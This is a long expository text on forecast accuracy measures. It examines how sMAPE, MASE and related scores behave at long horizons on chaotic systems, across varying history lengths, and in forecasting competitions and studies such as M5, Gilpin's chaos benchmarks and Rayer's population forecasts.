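The M5 organisers could not exclude series with zeros, because sporadic sales were part of what they wanted to test. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes the data as daily unit sales of 3,049 Walmart products in ten stores, with totals by product, department, store and state. It was the first M competition to include series with many zeros. On such data, sMAPE can favour forecasts of zero for individual products, which would add up to almost no sales for a whole store.

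Makridakis and colleagues wanted a measure that rewards forecasts of the mean. Means suit data that are summed into totals, because they add up across products, while medians generally do not. Their choice also met Hyndman's request, made after M4, for measures that correspond to a well-known property of the forecast distribution.

The organisers chose the weighted root mean squared scaled error. For each series, it divides the mean squared error over the 28 test days by the mean squared error of one-step naive forecasts in the history, then takes the square root. Forecasting the mean minimises expected squared error, which suited the organisers' aim. The final score is an average across series, weighted by recent sales in dollars, so a product with high revenue counted for more than one that rarely sold. M4 had weighted all series equally.

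## Tests at long horizons

The longest horizon in the M4 competition was 48 steps. Forecasts of simulated physical systems often run to 300 steps or more, and many researchers still score each one with a single sMAPE averaged over all steps. At that length, most of the average can come from steps at which every method has already failed.

### What an average over 300 steps hides

Suppose methods J and K forecast the same series 300 steps ahead. Over the first 10 steps, J is accurate and K is mediocre. From step 11, neither forecast is related to the actual values. The table gives their average sAPE, along with that of a naive forecast.

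| Steps | Method J | Method K | Naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 65 | 100 |
| 11–300 | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| All 300 | 125.8 | 127.8 | 129.0 |

K's error is 13 times J's over the first 10 steps but only 1.6 percent higher over all 300. A reader who saw only the last row would conclude that the two methods are about equally good and that neither is much better than repeating the last value.

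The long average can also rank the wrong method first. If K scored 127 instead of 130 on the late steps, its overall sMAPE would be 124.9 and it would beat J, even though its late forecasts would still be unusable and J is 60 points better on the forecasts that matter.

### Chaotic systems as a test case

This effect is easy to see in simulated chaotic systems, because the researcher can compute the true future and knows that point forecasts must eventually fail. A chaotic system follows fixed equations, but small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. The Lyapunov time is the time in which a small error grows, on average, by a factor of e (about 2.7). Over ten Lyapunov times, an error grows about 22,000-fold unless it first reaches the size of the system's own fluctuations. Making the initial error ten times smaller therefore extends a good forecast by only about 2.3 Lyapunov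 times.

Gilpin (2023), in *Model scale versus domain knowledge in statistical forecasting of chaotic systems*, compared 24 methods on 135 chaotic systems, including Lorenz's model of convection. Each method had 1,000 points of history, about 11 Lyapunov times on average, and forecast up to five times that length ahead. The main score was a running sMAPE, which averages all steps up to a given horizon. General-purpose neural networks such as N-BEATS did best, and the best model's running sMAPE stayed below 50 for an average of 13.9 Lyapunov times.

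Gilpin found that the ranking of methods stayed stable as the horizon grew a hundredfold, because an early advantage compounds in a chaotic system. Differences between systems were harder to see at long horizons. For nearly every method, the error at about one Lyapunov time correlated more closely with the method's time-averaged error than the error at any other single horizon did. Gilpin's explanation is that one Lyapunov time is long enough for differences between systems to appear, but too short for instabilities and timing errors to make the errors level off and hide those differences. The large neural networks nevertheless became more alike at long horizons, which suggests that the same systems were hardest for all of them to forecast.

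In *Zero-Shot Forecasting of Chaotic Systems*, Zhang and Gilpin (2024) used the same 135 systems for a harder test. They generated 20 series per system from different starting points, 2,700 in all, each with 512 points of history and 300 test points. At 30 points per Lyapunov time, the test points cover about ten Lyapunov times. Each method forecast each coordinate of a system without using the others. The main question was whether Chronos, a model pretrained on a large collection of time series from other fields, could forecast these systems without further training.

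Zhang and Gilpin reported the valid prediction time as well as sMAPE. This is the first horizon at which sMAPE exceeds a threshold of 30. A single forecast has an sAPE of 30 when it is 35 percent too high or 26 percent too low. Across the 135 systems, the three largest of the five Chronos models had statistically indistinguishable median valid prediction times, and the two smaller models did significantly worse. The three largest also beat every model that Zhang and Gilpin trained directly on the history, except N-BEATS.

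The best valid prediction times were only about one Lyapunov time, or 30 of the 300 test steps. For a typical series, around 90 percent of the test period comes after the forecast has failed by this standard, so an sMAPE over the whole period mostly measures error in those later steps.

Zhang and Gilpin noticed that the error curves of different methods looked alike and checked whether the measures were insensitive. When they gave the trained models all the coordinates of a system at once, sMAPE fell and valid prediction times rose. The measures therefore respond to a large change in difficulty, but this does not show that they can distinguish two methods of similar quality late in the test.

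The two studies' prediction times, 14 Lyapunov times and 1, are not comparable. The models in the 2023 study received every coordinate and more finely spaced data. The definitions also differ, since the earlier figure uses a threshold of 50 and is a mean across systems, while the later one is a median. This last difference matters because prediction times vary widely. For Chronos, their distribution across starting points is nearly exponential. If an exponential distribution has a median of one Lyapunov time, its mean is 1.44, and one forecast in eight lasts longer than three. Zhang and Gilpin show a forecast of the Lorenz system that stays accurate for more than three Lyapunov times and a much worse one by the same model from another starting point, so a single plotted example is weak evidence about a method.

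### Scores that converge as the horizon grows

*Predicting the Unpredictable* (Yao and Jiang, 2026) reports sMAPE at three horizons for the paper's own method, PAC-LLM, and nine others. PAC-LLM combines a pretrained language model with features designed for chaotic data. Each method received only 30 points of history. The table shows seven of the ten methods on the Lorenz system. The column for steps 121–300 is calculated from the published scores and assumes that each score averages all steps up to its horizon.

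| Method | Steps 1–30 | Steps 1–120 | Steps 1–300 | Steps 121–300 | Valid prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-LLM | 8.14 | 23.93 | 81.51 | 119.9 | 4.57 |
| TimesNet | 12.55 | 38.69 | 93.31 | 129.7 | 3.40 |
| LSTNet | 18.47 | 76.65 | 110.72 | 133.4 | 1.97 |
| N-BEATS | 23.11 | 72.29 | 112.92 | 140.0 | 1.20 |
| nVAR | 33.39 | 115.27 | 144.49 | 164.0 | 1.17 |
| Echo state network | 81.28 | 119.78 | 132.94 | 141.7 | 0.13 |
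| Panda | 137.21 | 142.20 | 142.65 | 143.0 | 0.02 |

The worst score is 17 times the best after 30 steps, but 1.8 times the best after 300. The scores of LSTNet and N-BEATS differ by only 2 percent over the full test, although LSTNet's valid prediction time is 64 percent longer. Panda, a model pretrained on chaotic systems, has a valid prediction time of less than one step, which suggests that 30 points of history were too few for it or that something else in the set-up did not suit it.

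nVAR fits a regression to products of past values. On the eight-dimensional Lorenz96 system, it has the lowest error of all ten methods over 30 steps (10.50, against 23.06 for PAC-LLM) but the highest over 300 (151.45, against 92.25). It is therefore the best choice there for forecasts one Lyapunov time ahead, despite ranking last on the 300-step average.

### Variables that cross zero

Many of the late scores in the table are close to 140, which is about what random guessing would score. Suppose a variable has a normal distribution centred on zero, and a forecast far ahead is effectively a random draw from the same distribution. Half the time the forecast and the actual value have opposite signs, and the sAPE is 200, its maximum. Otherwise it averages 88, so the overall average is 144. A method that stays well above 144 is doing worse than guessing, as nVAR does on steps 121–300, probably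 because its forecasts are outside the range of the data.

The level of the symmetric percentage error depends on where zero lies. The next table gives the expected scores of three long-range forecasts for a normally distributed variable, first with a mean of zero and then after adding ten standard deviations to every actual value and forecast. Squared error is in units of the variance and is the same in both cases.

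| Forecast | Squared error | sMAPE, mean of zero | sMAPE after adding 10 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mean | 1 | 200 | 8.0 |
| One standard deviation above the mean | 2 | 135 | 11.5 |
| A random draw | 2 | 144 | 11.3 |

Once the system is no longer predictable, the mean has the lowest squared error of any forecast. If the mean is zero, that forecast gets the worst possible sMAPE, and a method can score better by guessing at random. After the shift, the mean scores best of the three forecasts. Errors still grow at the same rate, so the Lyapunov time is unchanged. But even a random forecast of the shifted variable has an sMAPE that levels off near 11, so a running sMAPE would almost never reach the threshold of 30, and the valid prediction time would appear unlimited.

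A valid prediction time can also end too early when the variable crosses zero. Suppose a variable swings between −10 and 10 and the forecast is always 0.1 too low. When the actual value is 8, the sAPE is 1.3. When it is 0.2, the sAPE is 66.7, which is over the threshold although the error is still 0.1. Averaging over coordinates or over earlier steps makes this less common, but a small error near zero still produces a large sAPE.

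Standardising the data, a routine step before training a neural network, makes the problem worse by giving every variable a mean of zero. Yao and Jiang seem to have scored their forecasts in standardised units. Over 300 steps, their method's mean squared error on the Lorenz system is about 1. That would be implausibly small in the original units, where one coordinate alone has a variance of about 60. One of the three Lorenz coordinates is always positive in the original units, so converting the forecasts back before scoring would have changed the results.

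Researchers in this field know of other measures and have reasons for preferring sMAPE. Gilpin calculated many of these measures and found that MASE and normalised squared error tend to grow without limit at long horizons, which makes averages hard to interpret. The methods still ranked almost identically under MASE and sMAPE. This supports the ranking in that study, but it does not help a reader interpret an sMAPE of 130 or a prediction time.

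### Measures of long-run behaviour

A forecast can diverge from the actual values and still behave like the system. A climate model cannot predict whether it will rain on a given day in thirty years, but it may predict the frequency of rain correctly. sMAPE does not measure this kind of accuracy because it compares values only at matching times, so the chaos studies add measures that do not depend on timing.

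Zhang and Gilpin used two measures at long horizons. The first, the correlation dimension, describes the system's attractor, which is the shape its states trace out over time. If the states lie along a line (dimension 1), doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbouring states. If they fill a surface (dimension 2), it quadruples the number. Chaotic attractors usually have dimensions between whole numbers, and the average across the 135 systems is 1.84. They compared the dimension of the forecast with that of the true series. The second measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares how often the forecast and the true system visit each region of the space of possible states.

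N-BEATS did best on both valid prediction time and correlation dimension, and models that forecast accurately generally also reproduced the shape of the attractor well. The exception was a small transformer, a neural network that processes its whole input at once. It reproduced the attractor's shape as well as Chronos did, despite relatively weak point forecasts. Gilpin had similarly found that neural ordinary differential equations, which learn a system's rate of change, reproduced the fractal dimension well despite comparatively weak point forecasts.

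The long-run measures can also expose failures that look ordinary under sMAPE because its values are capped. In Yao and Jiang's test on the three-dimensional Rössler system, nVAR has an sMAPE of 171.89 over 300 steps, while two other methods score 133 and 146. Its error in correlation dimension is 1,223, while every other method's is below 0.4. No set of points in three-dimensional space has a dimension above 3, so the estimate must have broken down, most likely because the forecast grew without bound.

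A forecast can have good long-run statistics without being useful for a particular date. A method that copied a long stretch of history would reproduce the attractor almost perfectly but get the timing entirely wrong. Zhang and Gilpin found that Chronos partly works this way, finding an earlier stretch that resembles the most recent points and repeating what followed. Its forecasts were better when the history contained a close match, and they depended on such a match more than those of N-BEATS did.

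### How much history helps on chaotic series

Zhang and Gilpin also varied the history that Chronos received, from 5 points to its maximum of 512. They extended the history backwards in time and kept the same 300 test points, so only the amount of history changed. The valid prediction time rose steadily as the history grew to 512 points, which span 17 Lyapunov times. This is surprising because the states of a chaotic system typically become uncorrelated after about one Lyapunov time, so older points should carry little information about the current state.

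To find out what the older points contribute, the researchers cut the history into blocks of k points and shuffled the order of all but the last block. When the blocks were long enough, Chronos forecast better from this shuffled history than from the last k points alone. Older data therefore seem to help by showing which values and short patterns are common.

If that explanation is right, old data should help less when the system is changing. In a further test, Zhang and Gilpin made each series shrink exponentially towards zero, and the valid prediction time fell as the shrinkage became stronger. sMAPE may account for part of the fall. A forecast that matched the timing perfectly but ignored the shrinkage would cross the sMAPE threshold of 30 once the true series had lost 26 percent of its size, however small the remaining values were.

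More input did not always help in Yao and Jiang's study. They chose the input length for three methods on validation data, again with fixed forecast origins, and the best lengths were 20 points for Crossformer, 40 for PAC-LLM and 60 for TimesNet. These models had already learned each system from a training series of 30,000 points, so they needed the input only to identify the current state. Chronos, by contrast, had to learn everything about the system from its input.

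Gilpin varied the amount of training data and measured the error at one Lyapunov time. Every model improved with more data, but nVAR and neural differential equations improved quickly at first and then levelled off at higher errors than the large neural networks. Either group could therefore have the lower error in a comparison that uses only one amount of training data.

### Monthly, quarterly and weekly series

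The best method can depend on the horizon even for ordinary business and economic series, which rarely become as unpredictable as chaotic ones within the test period. *ModelRadar* (Cerqueira, Roque and Soares, 2025) compared 24 methods by sMAPE on 75,797 monthly and quarterly series from past competitions. The forecasts extended one year ahead, or 12 steps for monthly data and 4 for quarterly. Automated versions of two classical methods, exponential smoothing (ETS) and Theta, were the most accurate at the first step. The neural network NHITS was the most accurate at the last step and had the lowest average sMAPE overall.

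NHITS is the most accurate method overall, but a retailer who reorders stock every month would do better with exponential smoothing. The change in ranking between the first and last steps cannot come from a changing mix of series, as it could in M3's error curves, because every series contributes to both steps. But 95 percent of the series come from M4, so the finding is largely about that collection. Cerqueira and colleagues also treated the first step the same way whether it covered a month or a quarter.

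In *Forecasting Revenue with Its Customer-Base Drivers*, Kim, McCarthy and Lee (2026) studied weekly card transactions at 966 companies. Average sMAPE rose with the horizon for new customers, repeat orders, order values and sales. The test windows cover the first quarter, the first two quarters, the first three and the full 11 months. Each window includes the earlier ones, which makes the increase look smaller than it is. If the sMAPE were 10 for one quarter, 12 for two and 14 for three, the sMAPEs for the individual quarters would be 10, 14 and 18.

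In the study, scores were also closer together on companies that are hard to forecast. On the easiest third, the researchers' model had an average sMAPE of 28.84 for weekly sales by customer group, 22.3 percent below that of an LSTM, a common type of neural network. On the hardest third, it scored 83.48, only 6.8 percent below the LSTM. sMAPE's flattening at high values explains little of the narrower gap. If every forecast in a group had the same size of error, converting the scores to log errors would give advantages of 22.7 and 7.8 percent. By this rough calculation, the model's advantage is in fact smaller on difficult companies. The flattening has a much larger effect at the scores of 120 and above in the chaos studies.

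### Four ways to report a long horizon

Separate scores for each horizon keep the most information. In the first example, they would show that J is far better than K for 10 steps and no better afterwards. But they do not produce a single ranking, and a table of 300 scores makes it easy for readers to pick the horizon that suits them. Individual scores are also noisy if each series has only one forecast origin. Scores for a few blocks of steps, chosen before the test, are easier to read and less noisy.

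A running average such as Gilpin's gives a smoother curve, but it reacts late because it still includes the early steps. J's forecast fails at step 11, but its running sMAPE stays below 30 until step 12 and below 50 until step 15. The delay grows with the length of the accurate stretch. If J had been accurate for 300 steps, its running sMAPE would have stayed below 30 until step 375. Readers can undo the averaging if the study gives the running score at two horizons. With scores S(a) and S(b) at steps a and b, the average for the steps after a, up to and including b, is

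(b × S(b) − a × S(a)) / (b − a)

The time until the error crosses a threshold, such as the valid prediction time, is easy to understand, but it ignores what happens afterward, including how badly the forecast fails and whether it recovers. The choice of threshold can also change which method ranks higher. Suppose one method scores 20 for 40 steps before failing, and another scores 35 for 100 steps before failing. With a pointwise threshold of 30, the first lasts 40 steps and the second fails immediately, but with a threshold of 50, the second lasts 100 steps and the first still lasts only 40. Zhang and Gilpin cite the 2023 study as a precedent for their threshold of 30, but the prediction time reported in that study uses 50.

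The length of the test also limits this measure. Yao and Jiang's test ends after ten Lyapunov times, and PAC-LLM's valid prediction time on the Rössler system is 9.53. Many of its forecasts must have stayed valid until the end, so a longer test could have given a higher figure. For recordings of a real double pendulum, which gradually loses energy, they reported seconds rather than assume a single Lyapunov time, which makes the result harder to compare with those for other systems.

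Dividing a method's error by the naive forecast's error at the same horizon shows whether the method still has any skill. In the first example, J's error ratio is 0.05 over the first 10 steps and 1 after that, so its late forecasts are no better than repeating the last value. A score of 130 does not show this. Averaging the ratios over all 300 steps would hide J's advantage again, since their geometric mean is 0.90 for J and 0.99 for K.

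Error ratios also depend on how well the naive forecast does. If a series repeats almost exactly, the last value is nearly right again one full cycle later, so even a good method can have a very high ratio at that horizon. Averaging over starting points does not help if the cycle always has the same length. Unlike a ratio of sMAPEs, a ratio of mean absolute errors does not depend on where zero lies, but it has no upper limit, so one forecast that diverges can dominate the average.

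## Studies that vary the length of the history

Most collections include some series with short histories and some with long ones, and methods often score differently on the two groups. One possible reason is that methods forecast better when they have more past data. But the long series may also differ in kind. They may be sales of established products, for example, which might be easy to forecast even from a few observations. MASE, unlike sMAPE, can also change with the length of the history even if the forecasts stay the same, because its denominator is calculated from the history.

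### How much a longer history should help

The benefit of more data is easiest to calculate for a random walk with drift in logarithms. At each step, the logarithm of the series changes by a constant drift μ plus a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation K. A forecaster can estimate μ by averaging the last m changes. The forecast of the logarithm τ steps ahead is then its last value plus τ times this estimate.

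The log error has two sources. The forecaster cannot predict the τ future shocks, whose sum has variance K²τ. The estimated drift is also wrong by the average of m past shocks, which has variance K²/m. The forecast multiplies this mistake by τ, so it contributes K²τ²/m. Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add up:

variance of the log error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

If the history is as long as the horizon, the two sources contribute equally, and even an unlimited history would only halve the variance.

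For normally distributed shocks, the median absolute log error is 0.674 times the standard deviation, and the tanh formula converts it to a median sAPE. If K is 0.1 and the horizon is 20 steps, 10 past changes give a variance of 0.01 × (20 + 40) = 0.6, a median absolute log error of 0.52 and a median sAPE of 51. With 40 past changes, the variance falls to 0.3 and the median sAPE to 37. The table gives the median sAPE for other history lengths and horizons.

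| Past changes | Horizon 1 | Horizon 5 | Horizon 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.4 | 21.2 | 65.0 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 18.4 | 51.1 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 42.0 |
| 40 | 6.8 | 16.0 | 36.5 |
| Unlimited | 6.7 | 15.1 | 29.9 |

Every row uses the same process and method. The length of the history hardly affects the score for forecasts one step ahead, but it can more than double the score for forecasts 20 steps ahead.

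The length of the history can also change which method ranks first. A longer history does not improve the naive forecast. If the true drift is 0.02 per step, the naive forecast has a median sAPE of 43 at horizon 20. It beats the drift method when there are 10 past changes, roughly ties with it at 19, and loses to it at 40. By expected squared log error, the drift method is better at every horizon once the number of past changes, m, exceeds K²/μ², which is 25 here. With fewer changes, the drift estimate is so imprecise that ignoring the drift gives a smaller expected error.

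### Pooling forecasts of technology costs

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used this variance formula to combine forecasts that would otherwise not be comparable. They began with the yearly costs of 66 technologies, including transistors, solar modules and many chemicals, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen significantly. Many of the series had only 15 or 20 values, too few to test a forecasting method on one technology at a time.

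Farmer and Lafond forecast from every possible origin, using the last five changes each time, which gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. They divided each log error by the step standard deviation estimated from the same five changes, and then by the square root of τ + τ²/m, where τ is the forecast horizon and m is the number of changes used. If the model is right, the results follow a Student t-distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom for every technology and horizon. For long histories, this is close to a normal distribution. The same scaling makes errors from histories of different lengths comparable.

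The errors grew with the horizon about as fast as the formula predicts, but the mean squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attributed the excess to autocorrelation and let each year's change include a fraction of the previous year's shock. They chose 0.63 to match the observed errors, which then fitted the predicted distribution well. With the same autocorrelation and K still at 0.1, the median sAPEs in the earlier example would rise from 51 to 67 for 10 past changes and from 37 to 49 for 40, so the longer history would still help by a similar amount.

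In tests with 4, 8, 12 and 16 past changes, the errors fell as the history got longer, by about as much as they should if each technology's drift is constant. But a technology needs at least 18 years of data for a test with 16 changes, and only 20 of the 53 have that many. Chemicals make up 39 of the 53 technologies but only 8 of those 20, because much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972. Part of the fall in error could therefore come from the change in which technologies were tested. Testing the shorter histories on the same 20 technologies would rule this out.

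Pooling also gives long series much more weight, since the number of possible forecasts grows roughly with the square of a series' length. US milk, with 79 years of data, supplies about a fifth of the 6,391 forecasts. Farmer and Lafond got qualitatively the same results when they gave every technology equal weight.

### Sample size and the ranking of methods

Sample size may also explain why older statistical methods beat machine learning in the 2018 study of 1,045 monthly M3 series. In *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019) suspected that these series, with 66 to 144 observations each, were too short for flexible methods. They collected 90 series from fields such as healthcare, physics and economics, and cut each to 1,000 observations.

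In one study, researchers compared five statistical methods, including ARIMA, exponential smoothing and a seasonal naive forecast, with five machine-learning methods, including random forests and Gaussian processes. The machine-learning methods predicted each value from the previous ten. The researchers trained every method on the first 18 observations of a series, forecast the 19th, added that observation to the training data and repeated this until the end of the series. At each training size, they ranked the ten methods on every series and averaged the ranks over the 90 series.

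For forecasts one step ahead, the statistical methods ranked better up to about 144 observations, the length of the longest M3 series in the 2018 study. With more data, the machine-learning methods ranked better. For forecasts up to 18 steps ahead, the statistical methods again did better on small samples, but on large samples the two groups ranked about equally, excluding the seasonal naive forecast. Cerqueira and colleagues suggest that machine learning may need even more data for the longer horizon. They also note that their machine-learning methods forecast several steps ahead by using their own earlier predictions as inputs, and that another approach might work better.

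The average rank over all training sizes hides this change because about 87 percent of the sizes are above 144, so the average mostly describes large samples. Even so, ARIMA has the second-best average rank for one step ahead (5.26, behind 5.11 for a rule-based machine-learning method) and the best for 18 steps (4.77 against 4.95). The statistical and machine-learning categories also overlap. One of the machine-learning methods is a penalised linear regression on past values, which is close to a standard statistical model, and the researchers call the division "a bit artificial".

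The same 90 series are used at every training size, but the test points differ. With 100 observations, the methods forecast the 101st value, and with 900 they forecast the 901st. All ten methods forecast the same values at each size, so the ranking at that size is fair. A change in ranking between sizes could reflect changes in the series over time as well as the extra data. Changes in the series are unlikely to explain the whole result, because 90 series from unrelated fields would have to change in ways that favoured the same type of method.

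The results apply to methods trained on one series at a time. The neural networks that later did best on M3 learned from many series at once, which partly makes up for the short history of each series.

### When older data stop helping

The variance formula assumes that the drift never changes. If it does, old data can make a forecast worse. Suppose the drift in the earlier example changed by δ ten steps ago. A forecaster who uses only the last 10 changes has a mean squared log error of 0.6, as before. For a forecaster who uses 40, three quarters of the data come from before the change, so the estimated drift is off by 0.75δ on average. Over 20 steps, this error adds up to 15δ, and the mean squared log error is 0.3 + (15δ)². The longer history is worse if δ is greater than about 0.037.

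Population forecasters have studied this trade-off as the choice of a "base period", the stretch of past data from which they project a trend. Rayer (2008), in *Population Forecast Errors*, tested base periods of 10, 20 and 30 years on 2,482 US counties, using censuses from 1900 to 2000. The target years were always 1960, 1970, 1980, 1990 and 2000, so only the base period differs between the MAPEs in each row of the table. The linear method continues the average change in population, and the exponential method continues the average growth rate. The last column gives the MAPE after averaging the forecasts from all three base periods.

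| Method and horizon | 10-year base | 20-year base | 30-year base | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 10 years | 10.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 9.6 |
| Linear, 20 years | 20.7 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 18.8 |
| Linear, 30 years | 32.8 | 30.6 | 31.0 | 30.1 |
| Exponential, 10 years | 11.0 | 10.1 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Exponential, 20 years | 23.7 | 22.7 | 22.4 | 21.7 |
| Exponential, 30 years | 4,488.7 | 57.7 | 70.7 | 1,537.3 |

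The exponential method is the drift method described above with one step per decade, so the variance formula gives a rough estimate of how much a longer base period should help. Extending the base period from 10 to 20 years should reduce typical errors by 13 percent at a horizon of 10 years and by 18 percent at 20 years. The actual reductions in MAPE were 8 and 4 percent. Extending it from 20 to 30 years should have helped a little more, but it made almost no difference. Longer base periods probably helped less than expected because counties' growth rates change over the decades, so the older censuses describe conditions that no longer hold.

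The MAPE of 4,488.7 comes from a few extreme forecasts. If a county's population grew tenfold in one decade, the exponential method predicts thousandfold growth over the next three. sMAPE would have limited each of these errors to 200. With MAPE, a few fast-growing counties make the base period seem very important for this method, although the base period had little effect at the shorter horizons.

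In an earlier study of US states, Smith and Sincich (1990) found larger errors with base periods shorter than 10 years, especially at long horizons, as Rayer reports. The formula predicts the same pattern, because the drift term τ²/m is largest when the history is short and the horizon is long. Smith and Sincich found no consistent relationship between the length of the base period and whether forecasts were too high or too low.

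In at least one study, a longer history made forecasts clearly worse. *The accuracy of general practitioner workforce projections* compares projections five years ahead based on 5, 10 and 15 years of history. The MAPE was 1.9 with 5 years, 3.0 with 10 and 4.2 with 15. Each figure comes from 14 projections with the same starting years, 1993 to 2006, so harder test years do not explain the increase. However, the 14 projections overlap in time, so they provide less evidence than 14 independent tests.

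The best length of history therefore depends on how stable the series is, which the analyst seldom knows in advance. For the linear method, Rayer found that averaging the forecasts from the three base periods was more accurate than any one of them.

### When long series are a different kind of series

Scores on short and long series can also differ because the series differ in more than length. Suppose a collection has new products with 10 past changes and established products with 40. Sales of the new products are twice as volatile, with K at 0.2 instead of 0.1. At horizon 20, the drift method has a median sAPE of 96 on the new products and 37 on the established ones. Removing the oldest 30 changes from the established products raises their score to only 51. The shorter history therefore accounts for about 14 points of the 59-point gap, and the higher volatility accounts for the rest.

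Steinmeister and Pauly (2024), in *Human Vs. Machines*, compared series of different lengths without shortening any of them. They studied monthly sales in 110 categories of semiconductor products and divided the categories into three groups.

| Group | Categories | Months of data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 29 | 92–284 | 222 |
| Medium | 31 | 296–359 | 324 |
| Long | 50 | 392 | 392 |

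Steinmeister and Pauly wanted to know whether industry experts have an advantage over forecasting software when little history is available. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, which collects the semiconductor sales data, publishes expert forecasts each May and November and updates them with an algorithm each February and August. Steinmeister and Pauly compared these published forecasts with automatic methods for quarters between January 2018 and August 2023. The automatic methods already had the sales figures for the first month of the quarter and had to predict the other two. The next table gives each method's MAPE divided by that of the published forecasts.

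| Method | Short, against experts | Long, against experts | Short, against updates | Long, against updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal ARIMA | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| ETS | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Gaussian process | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.76 |

All four methods do better on the long series relative to the experts, as one would expect if people cope with limited data better than the methods do, but better on the short series relative to the algorithmic updates. Differences in the baselines' accuracy could explain this reversal, so neither comparison isolates the effect of history on the automatic methods. The four methods beat the published forecasts in every group, and Steinmeister and Pauly concluded that length had no impact on their comparative performance.

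Their design could hardly have detected such an effect. The groups contain different products, and the broader categories, including the market total, tend to have more consistent histories. Totals are usually smoother than their parts, which would make the long group easier to forecast.

Even the short series had about 154 months of data on average when the test period began, compared with 324 for the long ones. For a random walk with drift, this difference changes the error variance two months ahead by less than 1 percent. Seasonal methods have more to estimate and could benefit more from the longer history, but the study provides little evidence about series with only two or three years of data.

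### Measures that use the history

Two series can have the same actual values and forecasts in the test period but different MASE scores because their pasts differ, as in the next example.

| | Steady history | Volatile history |
|---|---|---|
| Past values | 98, 100, 99, 101, 100 | 60, 90, 70, 110, 100 |
| Average naive error in the history | 1.5 | 25 |
| Actual values | 100, 120 | 100, 120 |
| Forecasts | 105, 110 | 105, 110 |
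| Mean absolute error | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| sMAPE | 6.79 | 6.79 |
| MASE | 5.0 | 0.3 |

Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues (2013) call this property counter-intuitive in *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* and credit the observation to earlier work. The scaling is deliberate, but it makes MASE unsuitable for measuring the effect of a longer history unless the analyst keeps the denominator fixed.

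Shortening the history of a single series can have the same effect. Suppose the past values are 60, 90, 70, 110, 100, 101, 99 and 100, and the forecasts again miss by 7.5 on average. With the full history, the average naive error is 14.9 and the MASE is 0.50. With only the last four values, the average naive error falls to 1.33 and the MASE rises to 5.63. A naive forecast would be the same in both cases, but its MASE would be 11 times as high with the shorter history.

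Short histories also tend to raise the average MASE across many series. The denominator of MASE, the average naive error, is a noisy estimate when it is based on few changes, and underestimating it raises the score more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. For the naive forecast of a random walk with normally distributed steps, this makes the average MASE about 6 percent higher with 10 past changes than with an unlimited history, and about 1.5 percent higher with 40. Davydenko and Fildes add that very small denominators, which produce extreme scores, are most likely in short series.

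The same problem affects the errors of Farmer and Lafond, who divided each error by a standard deviation estimated from the history. They show that this multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of past changes. The factor is 3 when m is 4 and 1.15 when m is 16. Without autocorrelation, the expected normalised squared error one year ahead falls from 3.75 to 1.23 as m rises from 4 to 16, but the variance of the actual log error falls by only 15 percent. The fall in the normalised error therefore greatly overstates how much more accurate the forecasts become. Farmer and Lafond's test of the model remains valid because their predictions include the multiplying factor.

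Cerqueira and colleagues used MASE after finding that sMAPE often led to division by zero. The MASE denominator does not affect their rankings, because all methods share it on a given series and training size. They also report that MASE fell for both types of method as the training data grew. If they recalculated the denominator at each size, as the standard definition implies, changes in the denominator could explain part of that decline.

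### A fair comparison of history lengths

An analyst can measure how more data affects accuracy by forecasting the same test points of the same series several times, changing only the length of the history. For example, with series of 61 past values and 20 test values, the analyst can give each method the most recent 11, 21 and 41 past values, which contain 10, 20 and 40 changes. The analyst should re-estimate each method's parameters and choose its settings again at each length, without using the discarded data.

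A researcher could run a test of this kind on Cerqueira and colleagues' series by forecasting the last 18 of the 1,000 observations from the 18, 144 or 982 before them. Zhang and Gilpin also kept the test points fixed when they tested context length on chaotic systems, as did the population and workforce studies.

Keeping the forecast origins fixed matters because some periods are much harder to predict than others. In Rayer's data, all the ten-year projections from 1970 and 1990 were too low, and all those from 1980 were too high. The starting year affected this bias much more than the length of the base period did. If the short histories had come from one starting year and the long ones from another, the difference between years could have looked like an effect of history length. Several origins are better than one, as long as every history length uses the same ones.

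The naive forecast provides a simple check on the design. Its sMAPE should be the same at every history length, because the last observed value and the test points do not change. If it differs, the analyst has probably altered the set of series or the test points by mistake. A seasonal naive forecast provides the same check as long as every history contains at least one full season.

Studies should report results for each history length separately. In the example with a drift of 0.02, the drift method has median sAPEs of 51, 42 and 37 with 10, 20 and 40 past changes, while the naive forecast has a median of 43 at all three lengths. Both methods average about 43 over the three lengths, which hides that the naive forecast is clearly better with 10 changes and clearly worse with 40.

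Some methods cannot run on very short histories, so the analyst should decide before the test how to score a method that produces no forecast. Steinmeister and Pauly required at least 24 months of training data so that the methods could estimate a seasonal pattern from two full years. For a model trained on many series, the analyst should also report whether they shortened only the input for each forecast or the training data as well.

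This design requires long series, so its results may not apply to series that are actually short. The last year of an established product's sales may look nothing like the first year of a new product's. An analyst who has both kinds can report the new products separately, next to the established products with their histories cut to the same length. In the earlier example, the new products score 96 and the established products score 51. Both groups have the same amount of history, so the 45-point gap is due to the type of product.

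## What large public benchmarks do now

Chronos and other pretrained models can forecast a new dataset without further training, so researchers compare them on dozens of datasets at once. Few of the benchmarks they use include sMAPE. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists the measures used in eleven earlier benchmarks. Six use MASE, and only two, the Monash archive of 2021 and TFB of 2024, use sMAPE or a modified version of it.

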